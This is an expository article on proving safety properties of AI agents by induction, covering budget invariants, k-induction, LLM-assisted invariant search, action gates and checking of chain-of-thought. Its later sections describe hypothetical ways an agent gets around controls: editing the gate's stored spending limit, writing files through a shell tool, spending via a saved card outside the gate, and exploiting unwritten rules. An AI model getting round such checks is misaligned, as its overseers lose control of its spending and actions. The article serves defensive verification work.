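# Proof by Induction for Unbounded Chains of AI Reasoning and Delegation

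## Unbounded chains and the idea of proof by induction

Proof by induction uses two finite arguments to prove that a statement holds in infinitely many cases. The base case shows that the statement holds at the start. The step case shows that whenever it holds at one stage, it holds at the next. Mathematicians use the method mostly for statements about whole numbers, and computer scientists use it for programs that may loop or call themselves any number of times.

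An AI agent is an AI model that runs in a loop and chooses each action based on what it has seen so far. It may start another agent, called a subagent, to do part of its task, and the subagent may do the same. Each reasoning step, action or handover builds on the one before, forming a chain whose length often can't be known in advance. A guarantee about such an agent, such as that it never spends more than its owner allowed, must therefore hold for chains of every length. The verifier is the person, program or formal theory that has to establish the guarantee.

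### How a run comes to have no fixed length

*Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) describes a design for texts far longer than a model can read at once. The text is stored as a variable in a programming environment. The model receives only a short description of it, such as its length and opening words, and writes code that cuts out pieces and can make new calls to the model on any of them. The environment runs the code and returns a short report on the output, and the model writes more code, until the code sets a variable named Final. If each top-level round adds c tokens (word fragments) to the model's window, which holds K tokens, there can be at most K/c such rounds. But any round can launch arbitrarily many calls, because the code can make calls inside a loop.

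Yang, Srebro and Li (2026), in *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning*, reduce the idea to two operations. A call pauses the current text and opens a new one that contains only the subproblem. A return closes that text and passes only the answer back. The texts form a stack, and the model reads only the top one. Yang and colleagues prove that a model can in this way perform computations exponentially longer than the text it reads at any moment, though the stack may have to grow exponentially deep. This result is a reason to build systems that allow long chains of nested calls.

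Many of the limits on coding agents are settings. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, subagents can by default start their own subagents up to three layers below the main conversation, and a user can change this limit. By default, at most 20 subagents run at once, but the total over a session has no limit. In OpenClaw, the default is five layers with up to five active children per agent, according to its documentation page *Nested sub-agents and authentication*. Those two limits alone would allow 5 + 25 + 125 + 625 + 3,125 = 3,905 subagents at the same time.

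Ehrlich and Blackman (2026), in *LCM*, set no depth limit in their coding agent, Volt. They warn that, without other safeguards, an agent may pass its entire task to a subagent with an identical prompt, and the subagent may do the same, so that no agent ever does any work. They prevent this with a rule that the caller must keep some of the work. The chain of identical handovers is infinite, whereas a chain is unbounded if it is finite in every run but nobody has fixed a limit in advance.

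### What tests up to a given depth leave open

Suppose a developer tests an agent at every depth of delegation up to N, and it passes every time. For any N, there could be a system that gives the same results but fails at depth N + 1. This could happen in a realistic system. In Claude Code, for example, a subagent normally starts from a message in which its parent summarizes the task, and these summaries could preserve a prohibition for N rounds and omit it in the next. The tests are still evidence, but inferring from N to N + 1 requires some reason to think that the extra layer makes no difference. The step case of an induction has to supply that reason.

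Zhang and colleagues' results show that a trend at small depths may not continue at greater ones. With GPT-5 and maximum depths of 0, 1, 2 and 3, their system scored 43.9, 58.0, 65.5 and 76.0 on a task that requires comparing pairs of entries in a long list. On questions about code repositories, it scored 58, 62, 66 and 58. A tester who stopped at depth 2 would have seen scores rise on both tasks and could not have predicted from them that only one would keep rising. The scores measure accuracy, not safety, and chance may account for part of the drop.

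Exhaustive checking can cover longer runs, but only up to a fixed length. Bounded model checking examines every run of up to k steps. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) defines such a check for agents. It also defines a weaker check for agents that behave randomly, which requires the property to hold with a probability of at least 1 − δ on runs of that length. Neither check covers runs longer than k steps.

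### States, runs and what one can claim about them

A proof requires more exact terms. A state is everything about the system that matters at one moment: which tasks are open, what text is in each agent's context, how much money has been spent, and what the files contain. A step is a single change from one state to the next. A run is a sequence of states that begins at a starting state and proceeds by allowed steps. The delegation tree of a run records which agent started which subagents. Its depth is the number of handovers in its longest chain, so an agent that works alone makes a tree of depth 0. Yang and colleagues' stack is the branch of the tree where work is currently happening.

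Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, model a run as an infinite sequence of states (a run that stops repeats its last state forever) and a property as the set of runs that satisfy it. A safety property is a claim that something bad never happens. Formally, if a run violates the property, then some finite opening stretch of the run has no continuation that satisfies the property. Staying within a budget is a safety property, for example, because later steps cannot undo overspending. A liveness property is a claim that something good eventually happens, and every finite stretch has at least one continuation that satisfies it. An agent that has not answered after a million steps may still answer on the next, so no finite observation can refute the claim that it will eventually answer.

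Adding a deadline turns a liveness property into a safety property. "The agent returns within 1,000 steps" is a safety property because any run that reaches 1,000 steps without returning has already violated it. Many ordinary requirements mix the two kinds. For example, "every task returns a correct answer" combines the safety property "no task returns a wrong answer" with the liveness property "every task returns". Alpern and Schneider prove that every property is the combination of a safety property and a liveness property.

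Alpern and Schneider (1986) say in *Recognizing Safety and Liveness* that knowing whether a property is a safety or a liveness property is enough to choose a proof technique. For safety, one looks for an inductive invariant, a condition that is true at the start and that every allowed step preserves, and for liveness, one looks for a well-founded order, in which nothing can keep decreasing forever.

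### Ordinary, strong and structural induction

Let P(n) be the statement that the property holds after n steps. Ordinary induction on the whole numbers is the rule that if P(0) is true, and P(n) implies P(n + 1) for every n, then P(n) is true for every n.

In *Induction*, Meyer and Rubinfeld (2005) teach induction with a professor who gives candy to a numbered line of students under two rules. Student 0 gets candy, and if student n gets candy, then so does student n + 1. The second rule, they explain, is shorthand for a sequence of statements, beginning with "if student 0 gets candy, so does student 1" and "if student 1 gets candy, so does student 2". Applying the rule 40 times shows that student 40 gets candy. Any particular number can therefore be handled by a finite argument without induction, and the principle of induction licenses all of these arguments at once.

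A second explanation uses the least number principle, which *Hilbert's Program and Infinity* (Zach, 2026) notes is equivalent to induction. By this principle, if any whole number has a certain property, then some number is the smallest that has it. Suppose that P fails somewhere, and let m be the smallest number at which it fails. By the base case, m is not 0, so m − 1 is also a whole number. P holds at m − 1 because m is the smallest failure. But then P holds at m by the step case, which is a contradiction. Similarly, if an agent ever breaks the rule, there is a first step at which it does so, and the step case rules out that step.

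If induction shows that a safety property holds after every finite number of steps, the property also holds in infinite runs, because any violation would have to appear at some finite point. This argument doesn't work for liveness, because a task can remain unfinished forever even though every finite stretch of the run is consistent with it being completed later, as in the endless chain of identical handovers.

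In strong induction, as Liben-Nowell (2021) defines it in *Connecting Discrete Mathematics and Computer Science*, the proof of P(n) may assume all of P(0), P(1), …, P(n − 1), not just the last. For n = 0 there is nothing to assume, so P(0) still needs its own proof. Strong induction suits chains in which a step may build on much earlier ones, as when line 40 of an argument rests on lines 3 and 17. The extra assumptions are convenient, but they add no power. *Induction and the Well Ordering Principle*, a chapter of an MIT course text, treats ordinary induction, strong induction and the least number principle as equivalent, in that whatever one can prove, the others can too. Strong induction follows from applying ordinary induction to the statement "P holds for every number up to n".

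Structural induction works directly on things made of smaller things of the same kind. A finite delegation tree is either a lone agent or an agent together with the trees headed by its subagents. To prove that all such trees have a property, we prove it for a lone agent, then prove that a larger tree has it if each tree headed by a direct subagent of the top agent does.

Induction can prove, for example, that every delegation tree has exactly one more agent than it has handovers. The claim holds for a lone agent, which has no handovers. If the top agent has k subagents and the claim holds for each of their trees, then those k trees together have k more agents than handovers. Adding the top agent adds one agent and k handovers, so the whole tree has exactly one more agent than handovers. The proof does not depend on how deep or wide the tree is.

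One could also prove this by ordinary induction on the number of agents, but Lehman, Leighton and Meyer warn in *Induction in Computer Science* that induction on size is often more cumbersome than structural induction. They add that structural induction is strictly more powerful only for infinite objects, such as infinite trees, and that this difference does not matter in practice.

Both halves of an induction are necessary. Let a careless agent pay 10 dollars at every step with no check, so that after n steps it has spent 10n dollars. Take the claim that it has spent at most 100 dollars. The base case is true and the claim survives ten steps, but the step case fails in one place, between step 10 and step 11, and from there on the claim is false for good. Now take the claim that after n steps the agent has spent 10n + 5 dollars. If this is true after n steps, it is true after n + 1, because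 the agent pays another 10. The step case holds without exception, and yet the claim is false for every n, because nobody checked the start. (It would be true of an agent that began with a 5-dollar charge already on its account, which is the sort of thing a base case is there to catch.)

### An agent with 100 dollars

A less careless agent will serve as the running example. It has a budget of 100 dollars and read-only access to its owner's files. At each step it may think, which includes reading files and changes nothing but its own working text; spend, which pays out some of the money; or delegate, which hands part of the task to a subagent with the same three options. A task returns when the agent working on it hands back a result. The owner wants proof of three claims:

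- Total spending, by the agent and all its subagents together, never exceeds 100 dollars.
- Nothing is ever written: no step by any agent in the tree changes a file.
- Every task eventually returns.

The claims about money and files are safety properties, and the claim about returning is a liveness property. The description so far guarantees none of them. For instance, it does not specify who checks a payment or how the money is split when an agent delegates.

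### What the verifier must know first

Before starting an induction, the verifier needs a description that includes every step the deployed agent can take. The description does not have to predict which step the model will choose. For the claims about money and files, it may also include steps the agent would never take, since a proof that covers extra runs still covers the real ones.

The label "read-only" shows how that can happen. Anthropic warns that a Claude Code subagent without the tools for editing and writing files can still change files through Bash, which runs shell commands. A verifier who saw no editing tools on the list and described the agent as unable to write could give a valid induction from that description and reach a false conclusion about the agent. A verifier could make a similar mistake about budgets. In OpenClaw, the limit on how many children may run at once applies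 to each agent separately, and a nested agent does not share the root agent's slots. If a spending limit worked that way, five subagents with 100 dollars each could spend 500 dollars in total.

Zhu and Wang (2026) are unusually explicit about this dependence in *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents*. They prove, from eight premises, that an agent which keeps rewriting its own subgoals stays within the task its owner approved. The premises include that every protected action passes through a single checkpoint, that the action checked is the action carried out, and that the model of states and steps covers everything those actions can do. They write that the proof does not by itself establish that a concrete implementation meets the premises, and they offer tests as separate evidence. In 48 cases where the agent's plan drifted from the approved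 task, their mechanism let through no forbidden state, and it completed all 48 harmless counterparts. Testing is therefore still needed to apply the proof to a real system, but it has to check only the description of the steps rather than every possible run.

Getting the description right is still hard, even when a language model writes it. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi et al., 2026) reviews 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing safe behavior in agents, and calls specification the bottleneck. On one benchmark, when language models translated plain-language descriptions into a formal planning language, only 24.8 to 34.2 percent of the translations had the right meaning.

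## Showing that every action in a chain keeps a property

Suppose the verifier has a correct description of every step an agent can take. To prove that no run ever breaks a safety property P, the verifier looks for an inductive invariant, a condition that holds at the start and that every allowed step preserves. Every state that satisfies the invariant must also satisfy P.

*Synthesizing Inductive Invariants for Distributed Protocols via IC3 and Large Language Models* (Cao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) states these three requirements for protocols by which many computers coordinate. If Init describes the starting states, Step the allowed steps, and a prime mark the state after a step, the requirements are Init ⇒ Inv, Inv ∧ Step ⇒ Inv′ and Inv ⇒ P. By induction on the number of steps, every reachable state (one that occurs in some run) satisfies the invariant and therefore P. Each check concerns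 one state or one step, so the same proof covers a run of ten steps and a run of a million.

### A true claim that fails the step case

We assume for now that the agent with 100 dollars has no subagents. Its state consists of two whole-dollar amounts: spent, which starts at 0 and is never negative, and remaining, which starts at 100. Thinking changes neither. A payment of d dollars adds d to spent and subtracts d from remaining, and the payment program allows it only if d is at most remaining.

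The claim "spent is at most 100" is true in every run of this agent, but it is not an inductive invariant. A state with 100 spent and 50 remaining satisfies the claim, yet the payment program would allow another dollar because 50 remain, bringing spent to 101. No run reaches this state, since the two amounts start with a total of 100 and no step changes the total. The step case still includes it, because the step case covers every state that satisfies the claim. Restricting the step case to reachable states would not help, since the verifier would first have to determine which states are reachable, which is the original problem.

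The remedy is to add the reason the state is unreachable to the claim. The stronger condition is "spent plus remaining equals 100, and remaining is not negative". It is true at the start, and thinking changes neither amount. After a payment, the total is (spent + d) + (remaining − d), which is still 100, and remaining − d is not negative because d was at most remaining. The condition implies that spent is at most 100, which is what the owner wanted. The stronger condition is easier to prove than the weaker one because the step case can assume more.

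*CIII* (Su, Bu and colleagues, 2026) defines a counterexample to induction as a state that satisfies the claim but has a successor that violates it. The state with 100 spent and 50 remaining is an example. Finding such a state does not show whether the claim is false or just too weak. If some run reaches the state, the agent has a real fault, and if no run does, the verifier needs a stronger claim.

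The owner's claim about files also needs strengthening. "No file has changed so far" can be true just after the agent acquires a tool that can write, and the next step may then change a file. A stronger claim is "no file has changed so far, and no tool the agent holds can write", which is inductive if no step gives the agent such a tool.

A condition can also be inductive but too weak to prove the result. "Remaining is not negative" passes the base case and the step case, but a state with 500 dollars spent can satisfy it. *Guiding LLM-based Loop Invariant Synthesis via Feedback on Local Reasoning Errors* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a short program that starts with the number 0 and adds or subtracts 1 in each of m rounds. The task was to prove that the number ends between −m and m. A language model proposed invariants that every round preserves, but they did not imply the result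 because the model left out an upper limit on the round counter. Told only that its invariants were correct but insufficient, the model then proposed the result itself as an invariant. Like "spent is at most 100", the result is true in every run but is not inductive, because a round that starts from an unreachable state can break it.

### Assuming the property for several states in a row

A verifier can use k-induction instead of strengthening the claim. The step case assumes P for k consecutive states and proves it for the next one. The base case must then show that P holds in every state that a run can reach within k − 1 steps. Ordinary induction is the case k = 1.

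*Interpolating Strong Induction* (Govind V K, Vizel and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a counter that starts at 0, counts up to 64 and resets. The claim that it stays below 66 is not inductive, because 65 satisfies it and leads to 66. But no state leads to 65, since the counter goes from 64 back to 0. The second of any two consecutive states is therefore never 65, so assuming the claim for two consecutive states (k = 2) proves it for the next. Ordinary induction needs the stronger claim that the counter is below 66 and is not 65.

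In the budget example, k-induction cannot prove that spent is at most 100, whatever the value of k. A counterexample starts with 100 spent and 50 remaining. The agent thinks k − 1 times, which gives k consecutive states that satisfy the claim, and then pays a dollar, which raises spent to 101. Payments of zero dollars could replace the thinking steps.

The verifier can exclude such sequences by considering only those in which no state repeats. This loses nothing, because if some run reaches a violation, cutting out its loops leaves a shorter run that reaches the same violation. *PKind* (2011), which describes a model checker based on k-induction, calls this refinement path compression. Every step must now pay at least one dollar, so spent rises each time. With k = 101, the step case still fails. Start from 0 spent and 101 remaining, and pay one dollar at a time. Spent takes the 101 values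 from 0 to 100, all of which satisfy the claim, and the next payment brings it to 101. With k = 102 the proof succeeds, because 102 different states in a row cannot all have spent between 0 and 100. (In *Using Dynamic Analysis to Generate Disjunctive Invariants* (2019) the step case assumes k + 1 states, so by that count the answer is 101.)

The step case at k = 102 has nothing to check, and the base case checks every run of up to 101 steps. If the agent paid in cents, the same proof would need k = 10,002, but the invariant about the total would still work at k = 1. The calculation also depends on leaving the agent's working text out of the state. If the state included text that grew with every thought, no state would repeat while the agent was thinking, and every k would fail again.

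For finite systems, k-induction restricted to paths without repeated states can prove every true safety property if k is large enough. *Linear Encodings of Bounded LTL Model Checking* explains that the length of the longest such path limits how large k must be, but this limit can be extremely large. Govind V K and colleagues add that any property provable this way in a finite system also has an ordinary inductive strengthening. It may be exponentially larger, though in practice the two tend to be similar in size. In some formal languages for infinite systems, however, k-induction proves properties for which no ordinary strengthening exists. Strong and ordinary induction on whole numbers are still equivalent, but that equivalence relies on being able to state "P has held at every stage so far", and a restricted language for describing single states may be unable to express the corresponding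 condition.

### Searching for the missing condition

Checking an invariant is usually much easier than finding one. IC3, a widely used search algorithm, builds invariants by excluding bad states, which can lead to a violation. It keeps a series of conditions called frames, where every state reachable within i steps satisfies frame i. When it finds a state one step from a violation, it searches backward through earlier frames for predecessors. If the search reaches a starting state, the property is false. If it runs out of predecessors, IC3 adds a clause that excludes the bad state, and preferably many similar ones. When two neighboring frames become equal, their shared condition is an inductive invariant.

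The search works much better when each clause excludes many states. In the budget example, ruling out 100 spent with 50 remaining still leaves 100 spent with 51 remaining, then 52, and so on. An effective search has to rule out every total other than 100 at once. IC3 normally writes its conditions in terms of individual bits, which works poorly for this kind of arithmetic. Su and colleagues show a small circuit in which the property follows only from the invariant r1 + r2 = r3 + r4. In IC3's usual form, the number of clauses needed to express this equation grows exponentially with the number of bits in each value. A language model that reads the design can propose the equation directly.

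Their system puts a language model, ChatGPT-5.2 in the experiments, into a loop with IC3 and k-induction:

1. The model proposes helper claims about the design. Bounded model checking looks for real runs that violate them, and any such run goes back to the model.
2. IC3 tries to prove each claim while assuming the others. This is not circular as long as each proof relies on the others only at earlier states, because the first failure of any claim would then come after a stretch in which all of them held.
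3. If IC3 runs out of time, k-induction with k = 3 either completes the proof or returns a sequence of states that blocks it.
4. The system removes irrelevant values from this sequence, and the model queries the rest with search tools and revises its claims. A quick check confirms that the new claims exclude the old counterexample.

The loop ends when the original property and the helper claims are inductive together. A run counts as a failure if the model changes the design or adds unproved assumptions.

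Su and colleagues tested the system on three processor cores, NERV, PicoRV32 and SERV, using 222 checks that the cores follow the RISC-V instruction set specification. Conventional model checkers, given up to five hours per check, solved 146. Of the other 76, the new system proved all 5 on NERV and all 38 on PicoRV32, though one of those proofs ran past the time limit. The checks replace multiplication and division with simpler operations, and the system failed when tested with the real arithmetic. It also proved none of the 33 remaining checks on SERV. SERV processes numbers roughly one bit at a time, so the shortest run that exposes a wrong guess can be close to 100 cycles, and bounded checking often misses it. An agent whose mistakes surface only after many steps would pose the same difficulty.

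Cao and colleagues combine a language model with IC3 to find invariants for distributed protocols, and their results show how much the structure of the search contributes. In one protocol, computers vote on whether to commit a transaction. When asked for a complete invariant, Claude Opus 4.6 ran out of time after 44 attempts. Its candidates contained many correct clauses, but some were too strong. One wrongly ruled out an abort after every computer had voted yes, although a computer may vote yes and then crash. When IC3 gave the model one bad state at a time, two calls to the model were enough, and the search took 171 seconds. The combination found invariants for all 29 protocols tested, compared with 23 for the model alone. The search ran on small instances, but the researchers then proved that each invariant is inductive for any number of computers.

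None of these results requires trusting the language model. Its guesses may be bad, or even deliberately misleading, but a separate program checks every requirement, so a wrong guess only wastes time. *LLM-Assisted Verification in Dafny* (2026) divides the work the same way for ordinary software. Claude Code writes the program and its invariants, tests the invariants on actual runs, and looks for counterexamples to induction. Dafny, a programming language with built-in proof checking, determines whether the proof is valid.

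### How a gate supplies the step case

Processor designs and protocols are explicit programs, so a verifier can write down their steps in full, but there is no comparable description of a language model's choices. Shi, Du and colleagues (2025) prove in *SoK* that no program can decide, for every agent, whether the agent will ever break a fixed set of permissions. They imagine an agent that simulates another program and performs a forbidden deletion if and only if that program finishes. Judging every such agent would require deciding whether any given program finishes, which no program can do.

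A gate makes this prediction unnecessary. It is a fixed program that checks each proposed action and blocks those that would break a rule. The model may propose anything, but the state changes only through actions that pass the check, so the verifier can prove the step case from the gate's rules without knowing anything about the model. If the agent in Shi and colleagues' proof ever attempts the deletion, the gate blocks it.

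Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail*, turn this into an explicit induction. The agent must submit each action as a structured record, such as a transfer with an amount. A fixed translation turns the record into a logical formula, and a solver tests whether the current state, the action and the safety rules are consistent with each other. If they conflict, the gate blocks the action. The induction is on the number of steps:

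- **Base case.** The solver checks that the starting state satisfies the rules.
- **Blocked action.** Nothing changes, so the next state is the same as the current one, which satisfies the rules by the induction hypothesis.
- **Allowed action.** The solver has found the action consistent with the rules, and the action does what its formula describes, so the next state satisfies the rules.

The proof makes two assumptions. "Structured intent fidelity" means that the formula captures everything the action does, including its side effects. "Immutable axioms" means that the agent cannot change the rules or the recorded state, or bypass the gate.

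The case of the allowed action also requires the formula to determine the next state completely, because the solver establishes only that some next state is compatible with the action and the rules. If the action were "pay whatever the invoice says", the solver could satisfy the formula with a small invoice amount, and the gate would allow the action even if the real invoice broke the rules. For open-ended actions, the gate should instead test whether the action could lead to a violation, and block it if so.

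Such a gap can easily arise, as it does in Wu and colleagues' own example, where an agent may transfer at most 500 dollars a day. The state records the total transferred so far, the current limit and the agent's privilege level, which start at 0, 500 and 1. One rule keeps the total at or below the limit, and another allows a limit other than 500 only at privilege level 10 or higher. Splitting a large transfer into small ones fails because the first rule blocks whichever transfer would push the total above 500. Raising the limit fails because the agent has only level 1. But the published description of a limit change specifies the new limit and total without requiring the privilege level to stay the same. A solver using only that description could set the privilege level to 10 in the next state and accept the change. Wu and colleagues' proof avoids this by using the old level, but proving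 that the total never exceeds 500 also requires the invariant that no action raises the privilege level.

In their experiments on this example, the gate made no errors with any of the five language models that produced valid runs, and each decision took 0.44 milliseconds on average. A conventional access check that looked at each transfer separately scored 50 percent with four of the five, because it did not track the total. The experiments are small, and Wu and colleagues present them as illustrations of the mechanism, but they confirm that a gate must store enough of the history to evaluate the invariant.

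David, Guarnieri and Gervais (2026), in *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems*, base the check on the record of past actions. Their gate allows an action only if the resources it would use, added to those used by all the recorded actions, stay within the budget. The action must also meet conditions on targets, types of action and where data may go. With a budget of 10,000 web requests, the gate allows the 10,000th request but no more. They prove by induction on the list of proposed actions that the allowed actions satisfy the contract, and the proof assistant Lean has checked the theorem. The theorem makes no assumptions about the model, which may be deceptive or under an attacker's control.

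This kind of check also changes which invariant the running example needs. If the gate compares spent + d with 100, instead of comparing d with remaining, then "spent is at most 100" is inductive without strengthening, because in the state with 100 spent and 50 remaining the gate would block the next dollar. Gate designers can often choose a check that makes the wanted property inductive in this way. This works less well when a cost becomes known only after the action. David and colleagues give the size of a server's reply as an example and suggest reserving an amount in advance. For an agent with a budget, the invariant would then be that spent plus reserved is at most 100, and the reservation has to cover the final price.

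The verifier has to prove the step case only once. *LEANGUARD* (2026) describes another gate built with Lean, in which the system checks all proofs when the policy is built. For each later tool call, it only has to run the finished program.

### Where the gate argument can break

The induction covers only changes that go through the gate. David and colleagues point out that if a tool acts by another route, its effects never enter the gate's record, and the theorem no longer applies. For example, an agent could use a credit card number saved in a browser to exceed its budget, and the record could show 40 dollars spent while the card statement showed 400. They therefore require that any tool the agent acquires during a run stay inside a sandbox whose only exits pass through the gate. The gate also has to sit where it can observe what the rules mention. A check in the operating system can detect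 a program connecting to a website, but if the traffic is encrypted, it cannot determine whether the program is requesting a page or submitting a form.

Shell commands are especially hard to check, because a short command can start a script that does almost anything. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) runs each command in a disposable copy of the file system, records its requests to the operating system and holds back its network traffic. The gate then decides from the recorded behavior whether to let the command take effect. In one example, an agent uploads a harmless report, copies a confidential inventory into the same file, and tries to upload it again with an identical command. The gate allows the first upload and blocks the second, because the label "sensitive" followed the inventory into the file. On two benchmarks for coding agents, the gate blocked every attack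 within its scope and wrongly stopped 2.3 and 5.0 percent of harmless runs. The scope excludes attacks through parts of the system that it does not trace, such as background services, and attacks that break no rule about files, networks or privileges.

The argument also fails if the agent can alter the gate. Suppose the limit of 100 dollars is stored in a file, and the agent changes it to 1,000. The change spends no money, so "spent is at most 100" is still true afterward, and the violation comes only with a later payment. A state with 90 spent and a limit of 1,000 is thus a counterexample to induction. The invariant must also include the conditions that the gate is running and that its limit is 100, and every allowed action must preserve these conditions too. Wu and colleagues assume this. Sistla and colleagues likewise assume that an attacker cannot alter the monitor, and they exclude attacks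 on the core of the operating system. Legitimate changes, such as a developer replacing the model or adding a tool, raise the same problem. David and colleagues prove by a second induction that if the system is safe at the start and every change preserves safety, it is safe after any finite number of changes. But they describe this as a schema, because whoever runs a real system must still show that each kind of change preserves the gate's control.

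A wrong translation can make the proof's conclusion useless even though the proof is still valid. If an agent pays 100 euros and the translation records 100 dollars, the gate's total stays within the limit, but the owner's actual spending may exceed it. An inexact translation is still safe if its errors are on the cautious side. When a script reads one file and then writes another, Sistla and colleagues' system treats data as having moved between them, even if none did. *LEANGUARD* denies an action when the evidence needed to judge it is missing, and it does not count text returned by a tool as evidence. This caution means that the gate sometimes blocks harmless actions.

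The owner's instructions must also be translated from ordinary language into formal rules. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) distinguishes coverage, which means that every relevant requirement appears in the formal policy, from faithfulness, which means that every formal rule has a basis in the requirement it encodes. To test faithfulness, a translator that has not seen the original text turns each formal rule back into ordinary language, and the result is then compared with the original.

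Such tests are necessary because a formal statement can be well-formed and still mean the wrong thing. In *Beyond Compilation* (2026), Lean accepted 87.2 percent of the statements that one AI agent translated from ordinary language, but only 57.7 percent passed a test of meaning. Most of the difference came from real translation errors. Newer models seem to do better. For two later models, a review of 54 translations that the automated judge had rejected found only 4 real errors.

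Comparing rules with their source text cannot reveal a requirement that nobody wrote down. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that although their proof rules out violations of the stated rules, an agent can still exploit a missing one. For example, if the owner's rule limits only what the agent pays during the task, the agent could sign up for a subscription that is free today and costs 200 dollars next month. The gate would allow it, and the induction would still be valid.

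## Checking written reasoning line by line

A gate works well for payments and file changes because a fixed rule can decide each one. But many of an agent's steps are lines of reasoning, such as "the contract allows a refund", and the owner wants to know whether the last line is true. Reasoning models write such lines in a "chain of thought" before they answer. Induction applies here too, with truth as the property that each step preserves.

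### What a valid step preserves

A line follows from a set of statements if there is no possible situation in which the statements are all true and the line is false. Suppose each line of a chain follows from the premises and the earlier lines. We can prove by induction on n that the first n lines are true in every situation where the premises are true. For n = 0 there is nothing to prove. If the claim holds for n lines, then in any situation where the premises are true, the first n lines are true, and so is line n + 1, because it follows from the premises and those lines. The last line is therefore true if the premises are, however long the chain is.

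The argument works only if each line relies on earlier lines alone. If line 5 relied on line 8 and line 8 on line 5, each could pass its check while both were false. Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Graph of Verification*, rule this out by arranging statements in a graph whose arrows run from reasons to conclusions and never form a loop. A statement counts as true only if every statement it directly relies on counts as true and the step passes a check. This is the same induction written as a procedure, but a language model does the checking, so a step may pass even though its conclusion doesn't follow.

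Such checks can be unreliable. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave a jury of three language models some program code, another model's security analysis of that code, and the reference answer. The jury caught only 4 of the 34 analyses that human reviewers had marked incorrect. It unanimously accepted a claim that null characters inside a text would make a program overflow its memory, although the functions that measure and copy the text all stop at the same null character.

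A valid step from true lines always gives a true conclusion, but that conclusion can be less probable than any of the lines it follows from. Suppose each of ten lines states that a different invoice is genuine, and each has a 95 percent chance of being true, independently of the others. The line "all ten invoices are genuine" follows from them, but its probability is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 percent. A valid step from a single line cannot lower the probability, because the conclusion is true whenever that line is. The probability falls when a step combines uncertain lines, and the drop can grow with the length of the chain.

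Checking that each line is close to the previous one fails for a different reason. Suppose a spending limit starts at 100 dollars, and each line restates it with a change of up to 5 dollars. Every line is close to the one before, but after 20 lines the limit may be 200 dollars. Induction proves only that the figure after n lines is within 5n dollars of the original, and that bound soon becomes too loose to be useful. Checking whether each line is a reasonable continuation of the last therefore can't establish that the final line is right.

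### Translating each line into logic

Feng, Weir and colleagues (2025), in *VeriCoT*, let a solver decide whether a line follows. A language model translates the text into first-order logic, a formal language for statements about objects, with words such as "not", "every" and "some". The solver, Z3, then tests how the formulas relate. The system keeps a set of established statements, which is empty at first, and handles the lines in order:

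1. The model translates the line, using the vocabulary of earlier lines where it can. If that vocabulary is too small, the model extends it and tries again, up to three times. If this fails, the line is "untranslatable".
2. The solver tests whether the established statements entail the opposite of the line. If they do, the line is a "contradiction".
3. The solver tests whether the established statements entail the line. If they do, the line joins them.
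4. If neither is the case, the model looks for missing premises in the question, the source documents or common sense. These must be consistent with the established statements, since contradictory statements entail everything. If the new premises close the gap, they join the set along with the line. If not, the line is "ungrounded".

A chain passes only if no line fails. In the published pseudocode, the system adds an ungrounded line to the established statements even after recording its failure, so later lines can rely on it. The chain still fails, but a pass for one of those later lines does little to show that the line is well grounded.

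In Feng and colleagues' example, the question is whether Charlie, who was born in 2005 and lives with his parent Bob, qualifies for a benefit in 2023. The first line of the reasoning repeats these facts, and the model adds them as premises. The second line states that Charlie is at most 18. To support it, the model adds the common-sense premise that a person's age is at most the current year minus the birth year. The third line states that a child of 18 or younger who lives with a parent qualifies. This follows from a broader rule in the source document, which covers children under 21. The conclusion that Charlie qualifies then needs no new premise.

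According to Feng and colleagues, the system would have reported an inconsistency if the second line had been "at most 15". But the premise they give sets only an upper limit of 18, which is compatible with an age of at most 15. To find a contradiction, the solver would also need a premise that sets a lower limit, such as that a person's age is at least the difference in years minus one. Without that premise, the line would be ungrounded, unless the model invented a false premise to support it. The type of failure can thus depend on which premises the model writes down.

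The tests used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, on three datasets: ProofWriter (small sets of facts and rules), BioASQ (biomedical questions about research abstracts), and the SARA part of LegalBench (tax law). In a second round, the model used the solver's feedback to revise the chains that had failed. All figures are percentages.

| Dataset | Chains that passed | Passing chains with the right answer | Right answers overall | Chains that passed after revision | Right answers overall after revision |
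|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter | 45.2 | 94.1 | 75.8 | 60.1 | 74.1 |
| BioASQ | 25.3 | 84.3 | 81.4 | 33.4 | 82.0 |
| LegalBench-SARA | 15.2 | 87.0 | 80.0 | 25.2 | 81.4 |

Most chains failed, usually because a line was ungrounded. A pass was strong evidence of a right answer on ProofWriter but added little on BioASQ. Revision raised pass rates by 8 to 15 percentage points, but accuracy rose only slightly on two datasets and fell on the third, so the feedback mostly made the text easier to verify. Training had a larger effect on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Its accuracy on ProofWriter rose from 47.5 to 51.1 percent after training on chains that had passed, but did not improve after training on randomly chosen ones.

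About 16 percent of the passing chains on BioASQ still had wrong answers. Since the solver had confirmed every step, each of these chains must contain a false premise or a bad translation, unless the reference answer was wrong. The method depended on added premises, and pass rates fell to 3.3 percent or less on all three datasets when the researchers turned off the part of the system that adds them. But another language model judged only 84 to 93 percent of the common-sense premises acceptable, depending on the dataset.

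### A valid chain with a false conclusion

Suppose the agent with 100 dollars has already spent 70 and wants to buy a market report. Its reasoning has four lines:

1. The limit is 100 dollars, and I have spent 70. (Premises from the payment record.)
2. So I can spend another 30. (From line 1.)
3. The report will cost me 28 dollars. (The seller's page lists a price of 28 dollars. Added premise: buyers pay the listed price.)
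4. So buying the report will keep my spending within the limit. (From lines 2 and 3.)

Every line follows from the premises and the lines before it. The added premise is consistent with everything the agent knows, and a judge would probably accept it as common sense. But this seller adds a 5 dollar fee at checkout, so the report costs 33 dollars and total spending would reach 103 dollars. The induction is still correct, since it proves only that line 4 is true if the premises are. Checking the logic more carefully would not help, but a gate that checked the amount charged would block the payment.

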